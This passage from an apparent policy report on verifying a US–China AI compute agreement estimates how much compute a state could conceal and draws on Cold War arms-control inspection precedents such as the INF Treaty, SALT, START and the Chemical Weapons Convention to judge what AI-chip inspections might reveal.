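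American AI companies have become more secretive too, mainly for commercial reasons. Fist and colleagues note that OpenAI published the design and training method of its GPT-3 model in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. They want companies to return to that kind of openness, but they also recommend that American agencies help companies "track and mislead" industrial spies. If that worked, some of what Beijing believes about American AI would be wrong, and Beijing would have reason to doubt the rest.

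Computing capacity can also be hard to judge from a building's exterior. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space, so it would probably hide a medium-sized project better than a very large one.

### How large a secret project could be

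How much compute a state could hide depends on the size of the sites that outsiders overlook and on the chips inside them. Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold for reliable detection by satellite was about 10 MW, but public researchers don't find every site above that size. Epoch AI says that it may miss many data centres smaller than 100 MW, and that these could add up to a significant amount of compute.

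The table shows how many sites a state would need to hide 200,000 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of China's estimated total. Running continuously, these could perform 10^27 FLOP in a little under five months. Huawei's chips at Horinger provide about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the chips in Google's newest building in Omaha about 1,400.

| Largest site that escapes notice | Capacity of one site with Huawei's chips | Sites needed | Capacity of one site with the newest American chips | Sites needed |
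| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 MW | 4,800 | 42 | 14,000 | 15 |
| 100 MW | 48,000 | 5 | 140,000 | 2 |

If Koopmanschap and Barten are right, a government would have to build dozens of small sites, or about 15 if it had smuggled enough of the best chips, and train one model across them. That would be a large project, but a feasible one if Harack and colleagues' pessimistic assumption about spreading out training is correct. If a rival's satellites were no better than those the public researchers use, two to five ordinary-looking data centres would be enough.

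Counting chips instead of buildings doesn't rule out a secret project of this size either. Estimates of smuggled chips alone differ by up to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 16 campuses like Horinger. Outsiders also can't say where most of China's known chips are. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Together the three probably have around 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than a sixth of the national total, so most of the rest must be in smaller data centres.

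Chip production does limit how large a secret project could be. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and a secret project with the computing power of 200,000 H100s would need about 263,000 of them. A government could divert that many, but its own AI companies would notice the shortage. It would also need many engineers to stay silent. The leaks about DeepSeek suggest that secrecy of this kind is difficult in China, although nobody can count the projects that haven't leaked.

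### What would settle the rest

The argument that there is nothing more to reveal is therefore reasonable for national chip totals and released models, but it fails for how states use their chips, what their companies haven't released, and anything a government deliberately conceals.

| Part of the gap | What public evidence shows | What would narrow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power of a large site | Usually within a factor of 1.4 | Permits and grid records |
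| Compute of a large site | Within about a factor of two | A look at which chips are inside |
| Chips in China | 1.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | A chip register |
| Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents | Cloud companies' customer records |
| Released models | China behind by 4 to 14 months since 2023 | Little, since anyone can test them |
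| How states use their chips | Leaks and a few company statements | Power sensors, network taps or auditors |
| Unreleased models and new methods | Almost nothing, except what companies choose to publish | Private test results, auditors or interviews |
| Small or concealed sites | Possibly nothing below 10 MW, and not much below 100 MW | Tracking chips from the factory, and inspections |

If outsiders' current range for the number of chips in China is right, a register of those chips would add about 1.6 bits to what Washington already knows. China should find this much easier to accept than its traditional attitude to counting warheads suggests. But the register would also have to be believable, and it would show which chips were smuggled, so Beijing might object for reasons unrelated to the AI gap between the two countries.

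The United States could find out, without China's help, how many chips Chinese companies rent. Many of those chips belong to American cloud companies, which know who their customers are but don't have to tell anyone. ChinaTalk recommends a know-your-customer rule, like the one that makes banks identify their clients. The rule would remove the largest uncertainty in the table of China's compute, though Chinese companies could still rent through intermediaries or from providers outside American control.

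Learning about unreleased models and methods requires access inside the companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the two countries give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies instead of waiting for new verification technology. These auditors could find out almost everything that satellites, customs records and public tests don't reveal. The proposal therefore depends on whether both governments would trust the auditors to report only violations.

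## Whether checks designed to hide secrets have hidden them

Arms control offers some evidence on whether inspectors can confirm one fact without learning others. Since the 1980s, governments have designed inspections to do this for missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical plants. These inspections have mostly kept designs secret, but they have done much less to hide how many weapons a state had, usually because the inspectors were there to count them.

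### A scanner at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but these missiles travelled on launchers that could move at night, so each side needed inspectors on the other's territory.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", with almost free access to any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused. The offer may not have been entirely serious, since Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad.

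When a treaty began to seem likely, American officials had to consider what Soviet inspectors could learn in American factories about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections at all. Officials nicknamed the original proposal "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal plant. By 1987 the two sides had almost swapped positions. The chief Soviet negotiator was offering access inside missile factories, while the Americans wanted inspectors to stop at the gate.

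The most difficult site was a Soviet factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official American history that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-25's second stage was 3.07 metres long, 20 centimetres longer than the SS-20's. The inspectors needed to detect that difference without studying one of the newest Soviet missiles.

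The treaty kept them out of the factory but let up to 30 of them monitor its gate day and night. An American X-ray machine called CargoScan would check each railcar that the Soviet side declared to hold a missile of that size. The rules are in FAS's copy of the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed in December 1989:

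1. Soviet staff marked the railcar to show where the X-ray beam should start and stop. They could shield any part of the missile that the inspectors had no right to see.
2. They attached radiation sensors to the railcar, inside and outside the permitted area, after both sides had checked that the sensors read zero.
3. The Americans pulled the railcar past the beam. The image could cover only the second stage and a short margin at each end, 339 centimetres in all. It also left out a band 139 centimetres wide along the middle of the missile, so it showed the stage's upper and lower edges but not its core.
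4. Both sides read the sensors. If the beam had strayed, the Americans had to erase the image in front of Soviet staff and scan again.

The Americans could also choose eight missiles a year and look inside their canisters. That alone would have been a weak check. If the factory had shipped 100 missiles in a year and five were banned (invented figures), opening eight at random would have had only a 35% chance of finding a banned one. The scanner let the Americans check every missile while opening very few.

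### What the scanner gave away

The CargoScan scanner started late and caused a diplomatic dispute. American inspectors arrived in July 1988, but the scanner could not run until Soviet officials approved the documents, equipment and operating procedures. In February 1990, with the machine installed, they objected to its use of magnetic tape, its safety procedures and the arrangements for operating it jointly.

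On 1 March, Soviet officials refused to let inspectors scan a railcar carrying a missile out of the factory. According to FAS's history, Americans guarded the railcar until 9 March, when Soviet officials took it away and sent out two more. The inspectors looked inside the first canister and checked the other railcars by hand, but scanned none of them. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. A team of experts then spent five days at the factory and agreed on changes, and the scanner was working by the end of the month, almost 21 months after the inspectors arrived. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

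Soviet officials later complained that some images were several centimetres too large. Such a small excess suggests that the scanner protected most of the SS-25's design.

Monitoring at the Votkinsk missile factory did not hide how many SS-25s were being made there, because inspectors at the gate could count the mobile missiles as they left (Arms Control Wonk, *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility*, 2009). A later treaty, START, kept the American inspectors there until December 2009. Shortly before they left, a Republican Senate aide told The Washington Times (2009) that the United States had been "radically bad" at estimating Russian forces before it had such treaties. Moscow wanted the monitoring to end, but a source close to the talks told RIA Novosti (2009) that the reason was the absence of Russian monitoring at similar American plants since 2001, rather than espionage.

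Inspectors under the INF Treaty also used a neutron detector at missile bases. The Soviet Union was converting some SS-20 bases for the SS-25, and American officials worried that a closed SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20. The SS-25 carried one warhead and the SS-20 three, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how an American team took reference readings at one base of each kind in 1989. Inspectors later compared each canister with these readings. If a reading differed by more than 50%, the Soviet side had to open the canister. It also had to open one canister that the inspectors picked at random.

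Each side worried about what the other might do to the detector. Soviet officials could examine it beforehand, to make sure it did nothing except count neutrons. The Americans could then test it again, in case the examination had impaired it. Between inspections it stayed in tamper-proof containers, in a store that neither side could open alone. These precautions were practical because the equipment was simple. It included neutron counters, a tripod and pocket calculators.

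### Green lights for nuclear warheads

Warheads themselves are harder to check, because a detailed radiation measurement can reveal a warhead's contents and layout. An information barrier uses such a measurement without showing it to anyone. The detector and a small computer sit inside a shielded case. The computer compares the readings with agreed thresholds, turns on a green or a red light, and erases the data.

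In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the agency could monitor plutonium from dismantled warheads while it was still in secret shapes. Their barrier checked whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed minimum. The third check protected the exact mass the way a high FLOP limit protects the size of a training run.

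The partners built prototypes and largely solved the measurement problem, but the initiative ended in 2002 with no equipment in regular use. Engineers at Sarov, a Russian nuclear laboratory, demonstrated a working system in 2009, but by then there was no longer an agreement that required it.

The United Kingdom and Norway started a joint project in 2007 to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify that another country was dismantling its own. In a 2009 exercise, they reversed roles. Norwegians played the hosts and dismantled a mock bomb containing radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, while British specialists played the foreign inspectors. Both sides could therefore make mistakes without revealing secrets about a real weapon.

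The inspectors used seals, and they searched rooms before and after the hosts worked in them out of sight. American inspectors had done something similar under the INF Treaty when they searched an enclosure, watched its fence while Soviet staff took an SS-20 missile apart inside, and then measured the pieces.

British and Norwegian scientists also jointly built an information barrier that could identify the cobalt. But inspectors could not be sure that the first object the hosts showed them was a real weapon, or that they could trust the barrier's green light.

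The second problem is hard to solve because the two sides have conflicting needs. The host fears that the device will secretly record its data, so it wants to examine the device alone before use and keep it afterwards. The inspectors fear that the host will use that time to rig the device to show a green light for any object. One partial remedy is to build ten identical devices and let the inspectors choose one to use and several to take home and dismantle before any of them has been used on a warhead. If the host had altered only one device, the inspectors would have a one-in-ten chance of using it. Altering all ten would give the inspectors several chances to notice, but they might still miss a well-hidden change inside a chip.

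Two physicists, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, responded by building a prototype around a processor from the 1970s. The processor has a few thousand transistors, few enough for experts to inspect under a microscope, and its makers designed it long before anyone could have thought of using it to cheat on warhead inspections. An H100 AI chip has 80 billion transistors, which favours designs for AI verification that keep the checking equipment separate from the AI chips and as simple as possible.

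### Comparing two objects without looking at either

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid secret electronic data. Their method shows that two warheads are the same without producing a readable measurement of either. It sends neutrons through each warhead onto an array of detectors, small tubes of gel in which neutrons make visible bubbles.

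Before the test, the host secretly puts bubbles into each detector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 200 bubbles in one detector and 700 in another. The host preloads the first with 800 and the second with 300. After exposure to a genuine warhead, every detector contains about 1,000. The inspector sees a uniform result that reveals nothing about the warhead. If a fake let through enough neutrons to make 400 bubbles in the first detector, the total would be 1,200. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about 32, so an excess of 200 would be obvious.

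The host could try to cheat by preloading a different set of detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which set to use with the reference warhead and which with the warhead under test. A host with two different sets has a 50% chance of escaping detection once, but less than one chance in a thousand of escaping it ten times in a row.

In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico tested the idea on arrangements of metal blocks. They could confirm that two arrangements were identical without revealing the pattern, and detect substitutions. In 2018 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a different method, which identifies particular isotopes with a beam of photons. A foil of secret composition disguised the signal. The equipment could distinguish a stand-in for a genuine warhead from a hoax. Neither experiment used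 a real weapon.

These methods greatly reduce the need to trust a computer, but they still require a reference warhead that everyone accepts as genuine. Inspectors might take one at random from a deployed missile, on the theory that no state would rely on fakes for its defence. The design also stays hidden only if the inspected warhead and the reference match. If an honest host put a warhead slightly out of position, the uneven bubble counts could reveal part of its design.

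For AI models, comparing hashes does the same job more easily. Neither method would help check a limit on national compute, because neither can reveal undeclared chips.

### Companies with secrets to protect

Governments have also had to protect commercial secrets, which matters for AI because private companies own most of the chips and models. The most successful precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and allows inspections of ordinary chemical plants.

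Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had the same argument about access as those who worked on the INF Treaty. In 1984, according to Coe and Vaynman, the office of the US Secretary of Defense wanted "unimpeded" inspections of all government-owned facilities. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected that any country could then enter a secret American site just by filing a complaint.

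The solution was managed access, under which inspectors can enter a site but the host controls what they see. For a challenge inspection, which one state requests because it suspects another of cheating, the host may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned or controlled substances are present, and let inspectors into only a random selection of rooms. If it withholds something, it has to make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way.

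Chemical weapons inspectors' instruments can work much like an information barrier. An analyser can compare a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and report only the matches, so a company's other ingredients stay secret. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires the inspecting body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to classify confidential information and investigate leaks.

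Chemical companies helped to design these rules and have since accepted several thousand routine inspections. That is good evidence that industry can tolerate managed access, but weaker evidence that nothing leaked, since a company that lost a formula might never find out how. The rules are also little tested under pressure, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. American law lets the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

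The confidentiality rules of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also bind only the people inside it. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

Governments failed to agree on similar inspections for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and by 2001 negotiators had drafted a protocol to add one, with managed access. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft that July. The US representative said the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk and would give little confidence that states were complying.

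The United States opposed intrusive inspections partly because its pharmaceutical companies had lobbied against them to protect commercial secrets, but it also wanted to protect its own research on defences against biological weapons. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet weapons programme that gives protecting this research as the main reason for American opposition to stronger monitoring as early as 1991, even after the discovery of an enormous secret Soviet programme.

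Biology is also harder to inspect than chemistry. A swab from a fermentation tank might contain a company's valuable strain of microbe, which a rival could grow. An AI model's weights carry the same risk, so the failed biological protocol is a warning about checks on models. Chemical inspections are the closer precedent for checks on hardware, since a count of chips gives a rival nothing to copy.

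### Hiding a design and hiding a number

Most of these methods protected a design while letting inspectors count.

| Check | What inspectors confirmed | What stayed hidden | What they could still count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory scanner | No SS-20s were leaving | Most of the SS-25's design | SS-25s leaving the factory |
| Neutron detector | A canister held one warhead, not three | The warhead's design | Canisters at the base |
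| Information barrier | Weapons-grade plutonium above a minimum | Exact mass and shape | Containers |
| Zero-knowledge comparison | Two warheads matched | The design of both | Warheads presented |
| Chemical inspections | No sign of banned activity | Processes and formulas | Declared plants, and their output at least roughly |

The New START treaty of 2010 let inspectors count the warheads on a missile, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The host could cover the warheads, but each had to have its own cover, so the inspectors would learn the number and very little else.

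For AI, these precedents support the hope that inspectors could check a data centre without learning how its models work. They give no comparable support to the hope that inspections could also hide the number of chips, because the governments had agreed to disclose how many missiles or warheads they had, so nobody tried to build a device that would hide the total.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial exception. For some widely used chemicals, a plant declares its annual output only in broad bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. If states declared AI chips in similar tenfold bands, the estimate of 1.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China would lie entirely between one and ten million, so Washington would learn nothing new from the declaration. But China could also add several million chips without leaving the band. Broad bands are tolerable for these chemicals because they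 have large legitimate markets and the treaty doesn't limit how much a country may produce, but a cap on compute would need narrower ones.

The closest case to hiding a level of progress comes from the Soviet Union in 1986, and it involved no device for hiding information. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in Europe, Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. Coe and Vaynman report that these leaders had come to think the military was mainly protecting itself from embarrassment and that inspections would hardly affect the balance of power. A government that is behind in AI might reach the same conclusion, but only if it thinks its rival would not exploit the news that it is behind.

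### What an AI trial would have to show

Laboratories can begin work on verification long before governments want a treaty. The Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor factory gates in late 1983, just after the first INF talks had failed. Harack and colleagues, citing Toivanen's *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies* (2017), think new ways of checking missiles widened the range of agreements that politicians could consider.

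The AI pilots described earlier mainly test whether the equipment can recognise forbidden work. A trial of secrecy would have to measure what an intelligent rival could infer from everything the system produces, including false alarms, repair requests and the number of devices. The organisers could set up 20 mock data centres, each with a randomly chosen number of chips, and have some of them break the rules. One team of analysts would see only public information about the sites, while a second team would also see the system's output. If the second team caught the violations but guessed the chip totals no better than the first, the output would not have revealed who was ahead. The same trial needs to measure both detection and secrecy, because a system can easily hide everything if it also misses the cheating.

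The trial should also let each side try to corrupt the equipment. One team would have time alone with the devices to make them report "compliant" whatever the chips did, and the other would try to smuggle out data. The teams could then swap roles, as in the British and Norwegian exercise. A commercial site would be a good start but not enough, because Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover it.

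Finally, the organisers would have to break something on purpose. At Votkinsk, if the scanner failed and the Americans could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could usually leave without a scan. In four hours, 100,000 of the chips in the first example could perform about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than 0.1% of a 10^27 limit but more than half of the 10^24 limit in the MIRI draft. A four-hour repair rule could therefore be harmless under the higher limit but let a state cheat under the lower one. A stricter rule would bring foreign engineers into the data centre more often.

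## What arms control data exchanges and inspections gave away

Governments have often let rivals learn how many weapons they had, either by declaring the numbers or by agreeing to limit weapons too big to hide. This rarely seems to have hurt them. But they mostly disclosed what their rivals could already see, and the two Cold War superpowers exchanged figures only once their forces were roughly equal. AI probably does not meet both conditions.

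### Battleships were easy to count

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the size, guns and total tonnage of the great powers' largest warships. Neither treaty provided for inspections, and Coe and Vaynman show from government papers that officials saw no need for them. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to learn of any new one before long, and American officials considered such ships "easy to count and difficult to hide". Spies might miss a ship that was slightly over the weight limit, but the Admiralty thought a small excess would hardly matter.

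Rivals learned little about each other's fleets from the naval treaties, but the treaties did make the ranking official. The Washington treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, or 60% as much.

American negotiators also had information from outside the treaty. Codebreakers led by Herbert Yardley were reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegates in Washington. The delegates were asking for 70% of the American tonnage, but in a telegram of 28 November 1921 Tokyo allowed them to settle for 60% if they had to. The Americans held out for 60% and got it. Japan lost at most 52,500 tons because of the intercepts, equal to one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed, since the Americans might have held out anyway. Hiding the size of its fleet would not have prevented this loss, because the telegrams revealed how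 far Japan would retreat.

### Why Britain kept inspectors out

The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, which were much harder to count. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. France wanted inspections to be sure Germany remained weaker. Inspections were practical, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament after the First World War and even the French admitted that this had worked.

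Britain refused inspections, partly to hide how weak it was. In 1932 the Admiralty warned the Cabinet that inspectors might discover that some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It considered the low stocks acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know about them. The following year the First Lord, the Admiralty's political head, called the problem the "bareness of the cupboard".

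The Cabinet worried about how inspections would look to allies as well as enemies. Under the Treaty of Locarno, Britain had promised to help France if Germany attacked. One Cabinet paper said permanent inspections would show the French that this promise was "of no use at all". Other countries might then have stopped relying on Britain, even if Germany had learned nothing new. A state that is behind in AI could face a similar problem if its allies depend on it for technology or protection.

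American officials also opposed on-site inspections because they feared Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. They concluded that the United States would lose more from inspections than it gained.

Nobody inspected Britain, so no one can know whether openness would have done the damage the Cabinet expected. But the papers show that the government kept inspectors out to hide its relative standing, not just a weapon design or the layout of a base.

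### Three inspections or seven

In 1951 the CIA assessed who would gain more if the United States and the Soviet Union opened up to each other. According to Coe and Vaynman, it thought detailed inspection of atomic research would help the Soviet Union most, because Soviet intelligence knew little about the subject. The United States would gain more from what inspectors noticed along the way, such as the state of the economy or how well soldiers maintained their equipment, because Soviet society was so closed. The CIA recommended keeping the most sensitive technical data out of any inspection, even though this would also limit what Americans could learn.

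Twelve years later, the two governments came close to banning all nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors could detect an underground explosion but could not always tell it from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Daley recounts that by early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven.

The difference between three and seven visits a year mattered more with better sensors. If scientists could narrow a year's suspicious tremors to a hypothetical ten, one of them a secret test, three random visits would have a 30% chance of finding it and seven would have a 70% chance. With 100 suspicious tremors, the chances would be 3% and 7%, and neither quota would deter much cheating. Daley points out that both quotas were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. Opponents of the ban could always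 raise the standard by describing another way to cheat, such as muffling an explosion in a huge underground cavity.

Soviet officials said mandatory inspections would amount to espionage. A secret American paper from 1963 acknowledged that access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets and improve America's ability to destroy Soviet forces in a first strike. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, so each one that inspectors helped locate would have been a greater loss.

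The two governments eventually banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they needed no inspectors, but not underground. Moscow had accepted inspections in 1959 in Antarctica, where it had few secrets to protect, so it did not object to them in principle.

### Satellites and the first missile limits

In 1964 the United States proposed that both sides freeze their numbers of long-range missiles and bombers and admit each other's inspectors. Moscow refused. American officials privately had doubts too, because Soviet inspectors at American factories might learn about warheads and the devices that help them get past missile defences.

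In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, a pair of agreements that limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers, with no inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites. (Their appendix dates SALT I to 1979, the year of its successor, SALT II.) The negotiators chose what to limit partly by what each side could already see. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers.

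Between 1964 and 1972, satellites improved, but the Soviet Union also nearly caught up with the United States. A freeze in 1964 would have left it well behind. During the SALT I talks, its land-based long-range missiles increased from about 1,000 to about 1,500, according to FAS's *SALT 1*. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, says this build-up had ended American superiority by the time the leaders signed. Because both changes happened together, comparing 1964 with 1972 can't show which of them made a deal possible.

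Even then, the two forces were only roughly equal. According to PIR Center (2024), a Russian research institute, each side initially wanted to limit the area where the other was stronger. Washington wanted to restrain Soviet missile defences, and Moscow American offensive weapons.

### Negotiating with the other side's numbers

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* shows that on 25 May 1972, the day before the signing, the American national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, was still arguing with Soviet officials in Moscow about how many submarines the Soviet Union had. The agreement would let the Soviet Union have up to 62 modern missile submarines with 950 missiles. Above a certain starting figure, it would have to scrap old missiles to make room for new ones. The Soviet side wanted that figure to be 48 modern submarines, but Kissinger said American intelligence believed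 it had only 41 to 43.

Kissinger also explained that he had worked out the figure of 62 from American estimates and given it to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later handed Kissinger a paper with the same total. The Americans were therefore negotiating over Soviet forces largely using their own estimates.

A high starting figure would have helped the Soviet Union. Each modern submarine carried 16 missiles, so 48 submarines would have carried 768. If the American estimate was right, the real number was between 656 and 688, and Moscow could have added 80 to 112 missiles without scrapping anything. The two sides settled on a starting figure of 740, which also had to cover about 30 missiles on older nuclear submarines. By the same estimate, Moscow could then have added only 22 to 54 missiles without scrapping anything.

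A freeze at current levels gives each state a reason to declare more than it has, although states usually worry that a rival will declare too little. An AI agreement that capped each country's chips at its current total would create the same incentive, so inspectors would have to check that the declared chips existed as well as look for hidden ones.

Kissinger suggested leaving out the starting figure. The Soviet Union would have to retire old missiles for any submarine it built after the signing. Satellites could watch both the construction and the retirements, so Moscow would not have to say how many submarines it already had. A chip agreement could likewise require each state to retire old chips whenever it installed new ones. This would hide the current totals, but it would work only if both states were willing to stop increasing them.

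Soviet diplomats relied on American information partly because their own armed forces told them so little. In a conference transcript published by the National Security Archive, Dobrynin recalled that the Foreign Ministry did not know the names of Soviet weapons and used the American ones. In his telegrams he called one Soviet bomber the "Backfire", and the only picture he saw of it was in an American magazine. He once asked the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, whether negotiators could visit a factory or an airfield to see what they were negotiating about, but they could not. Dobrynin said Soviet diplomats came to feel that the Americans knew more about Soviet forces than the diplomats themselves did.

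### What the SALT II figures showed

In SALT II, signed in June 1979, the Soviet Union supplied official figures for its forces. The two sides had agreed on the numbers as of 1 November 1978, and FAS (1979) reproduces them. The table's totals are sums of the declared categories.

| Declared on 1 November 1978 | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launchers for land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
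| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |
| Missile launchers for multiple-warhead missiles (included above) | 1,046 | 704 |

The Soviet Union was ahead by about 10% in total, but the United States had almost 50% more launchers for missiles that could each hit several targets. Neither country led on every measure in the table, which probably made the figures easier to publish.

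The declaration does not seem to have surprised American officials. According to FAS, the United States neither required the data for verification nor relied on it. The data was meant to ensure that both sides applied the same definitions. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had said in a secret hearing in November 1977 that the treaty would make the Soviet Union give up about 300 missile launchers and bombers (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *Briefings on SALT Negotiations*, 1978). Based on the figures declared a year later, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 to reach the treaty's eventual ceiling of 2,250. The ceiling was still under negotiation when Vance spoke, so the comparison is rough, but American estimates were evidently close.

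A second declaration showed how fast each side was adding launchers, which a single one could not. By the day of the signing, the Soviet Union had 752 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, 48 more than seven and a half months earlier, while the American number had not changed. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have caught up in just under four years.

The figures left out much, including missile accuracy and how many warheads each side had in storage. They also left out the Soviet Backfire bomber, because the two sides could not agree on whether it was a heavy bomber. Brezhnev promised separately to build no more than 30 a year.

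SALT II never came into force, because President Carter asked the Senate to delay the vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both countries said they would observe it anyway, and neither appears to have suffered from publishing its numbers.

### What START revealed, and what it left uncertain

The 1991 START treaty required much more openness. Each side declared the numbers, types and locations of its missiles, launchers and bombers, announced many of their movements in advance, and let inspectors check the declarations.

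Mobile missiles were a particular problem because they survived by being hard to find. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from an earlier stage of the talks describes a proposal by the American negotiator Paul Nitze to keep the missiles in agreed areas, where satellites and inspectors could count them. Only a few could leave at a time, with notice, except in an emergency dispersal. The final treaty used a similar scheme, so each side could know how many mobile missiles the other had without always knowing where they were.

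The two sides also simplified the counting of warheads by treating each type of missile as carrying a fixed number, under the treaty text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor. This could make a force look stronger than it was. Official Russian data for January 1997 attributed 3,700 warheads to 762 land-based missile systems, but the real total may have been different, because every heavy missile counted as carrying ten warheads and some carried only one. A register of AI chips would likewise show only the maximum capability of the declared chips.

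New START, which replaced the treaty in 2011, counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles. The two countries exchanged data twice a year, notified each other of changes, and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year.

### Sharing data from missile tests

The most sensitive information was telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios back to its engineers during a test. A rival that can read these signals can estimate how much the missile can carry and how well its engines work. Telemetry is probably the closest Cold War equivalent to the records of an AI training run, since both show how well a state's next missile or model is performing.

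SALT II banned encrypting telemetry only when it would prevent the other side from checking compliance, so each side had to guess which signals the other needed. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) counts Soviet encryption of test data among the violations of SALT II. START generally banned encryption and required each side to hand over recordings of its tests.

Under New START the two countries shared much less. They exchanged telemetry from an equal number of launches, up to five a year, and the testing country chose which ones. Russia was developing new missiles while the United States mostly tested old ones, so the United States would have learned more than Russia from a full exchange. The treaty's limits could also be checked without telemetry. The two countries had nearly equal forces and decades of experience in checking them, but even they had become less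 willing to share data that showed how good the next weapon would be.

### How the exchanges ended

New START inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures (Perkovich, *No Losers*). President Vladimir Putin complained that Western countries wanted to inspect Russian bases while helping Ukraine attack them. Ukrainian drones had struck a base for nuclear bombers a few months earlier. Satellites and spies could have found a large air base without the treaty, so the episode is weak evidence that the inspections did any damage. But it shows how quickly a government may stop tolerating foreign inspectors once it thinks an attack is possible.

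The United States then stopped providing its own data. In its report on 2024, the State Department said it could no longer confirm that Russia was below the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, but thought any excess was small. Intelligence could still give a fairly good estimate of Russia's strength, but not one precise enough to check the limit. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

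Treaty data can be useful even if it only confirms what intelligence agencies have already found. Egel and Vaynman give the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over each other's territory and share the photographs. In 2014 the United States could use those images to discuss Russian activity in Ukraine with allies and adversaries without revealing how its intelligence agencies worked.

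### What makes a check intrusive

Coe and Vaynman give two reasons why some limits need more revealing inspections than others. First, some weapons are harder to recognise. Inspectors have to look in more places, and more closely, if a weapon is small, quick to build, or similar to something civilian. Second, inspectors may see unrelated military secrets at the site. There may be a dozen of these in a weapons plant and none in a civilian factory.

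A ban on turning nuclear material into bombs would require far more intrusive inspections than a ban on producing the material. Production takes large, slow plants, and a country usually has only a few of them. Turning the material into a bomb is a small job that could happen at any of the country's military bases and look like ordinary work with explosives.

By the same reasoning, counting the chips in large data centres is much less intrusive than checking what they are doing.

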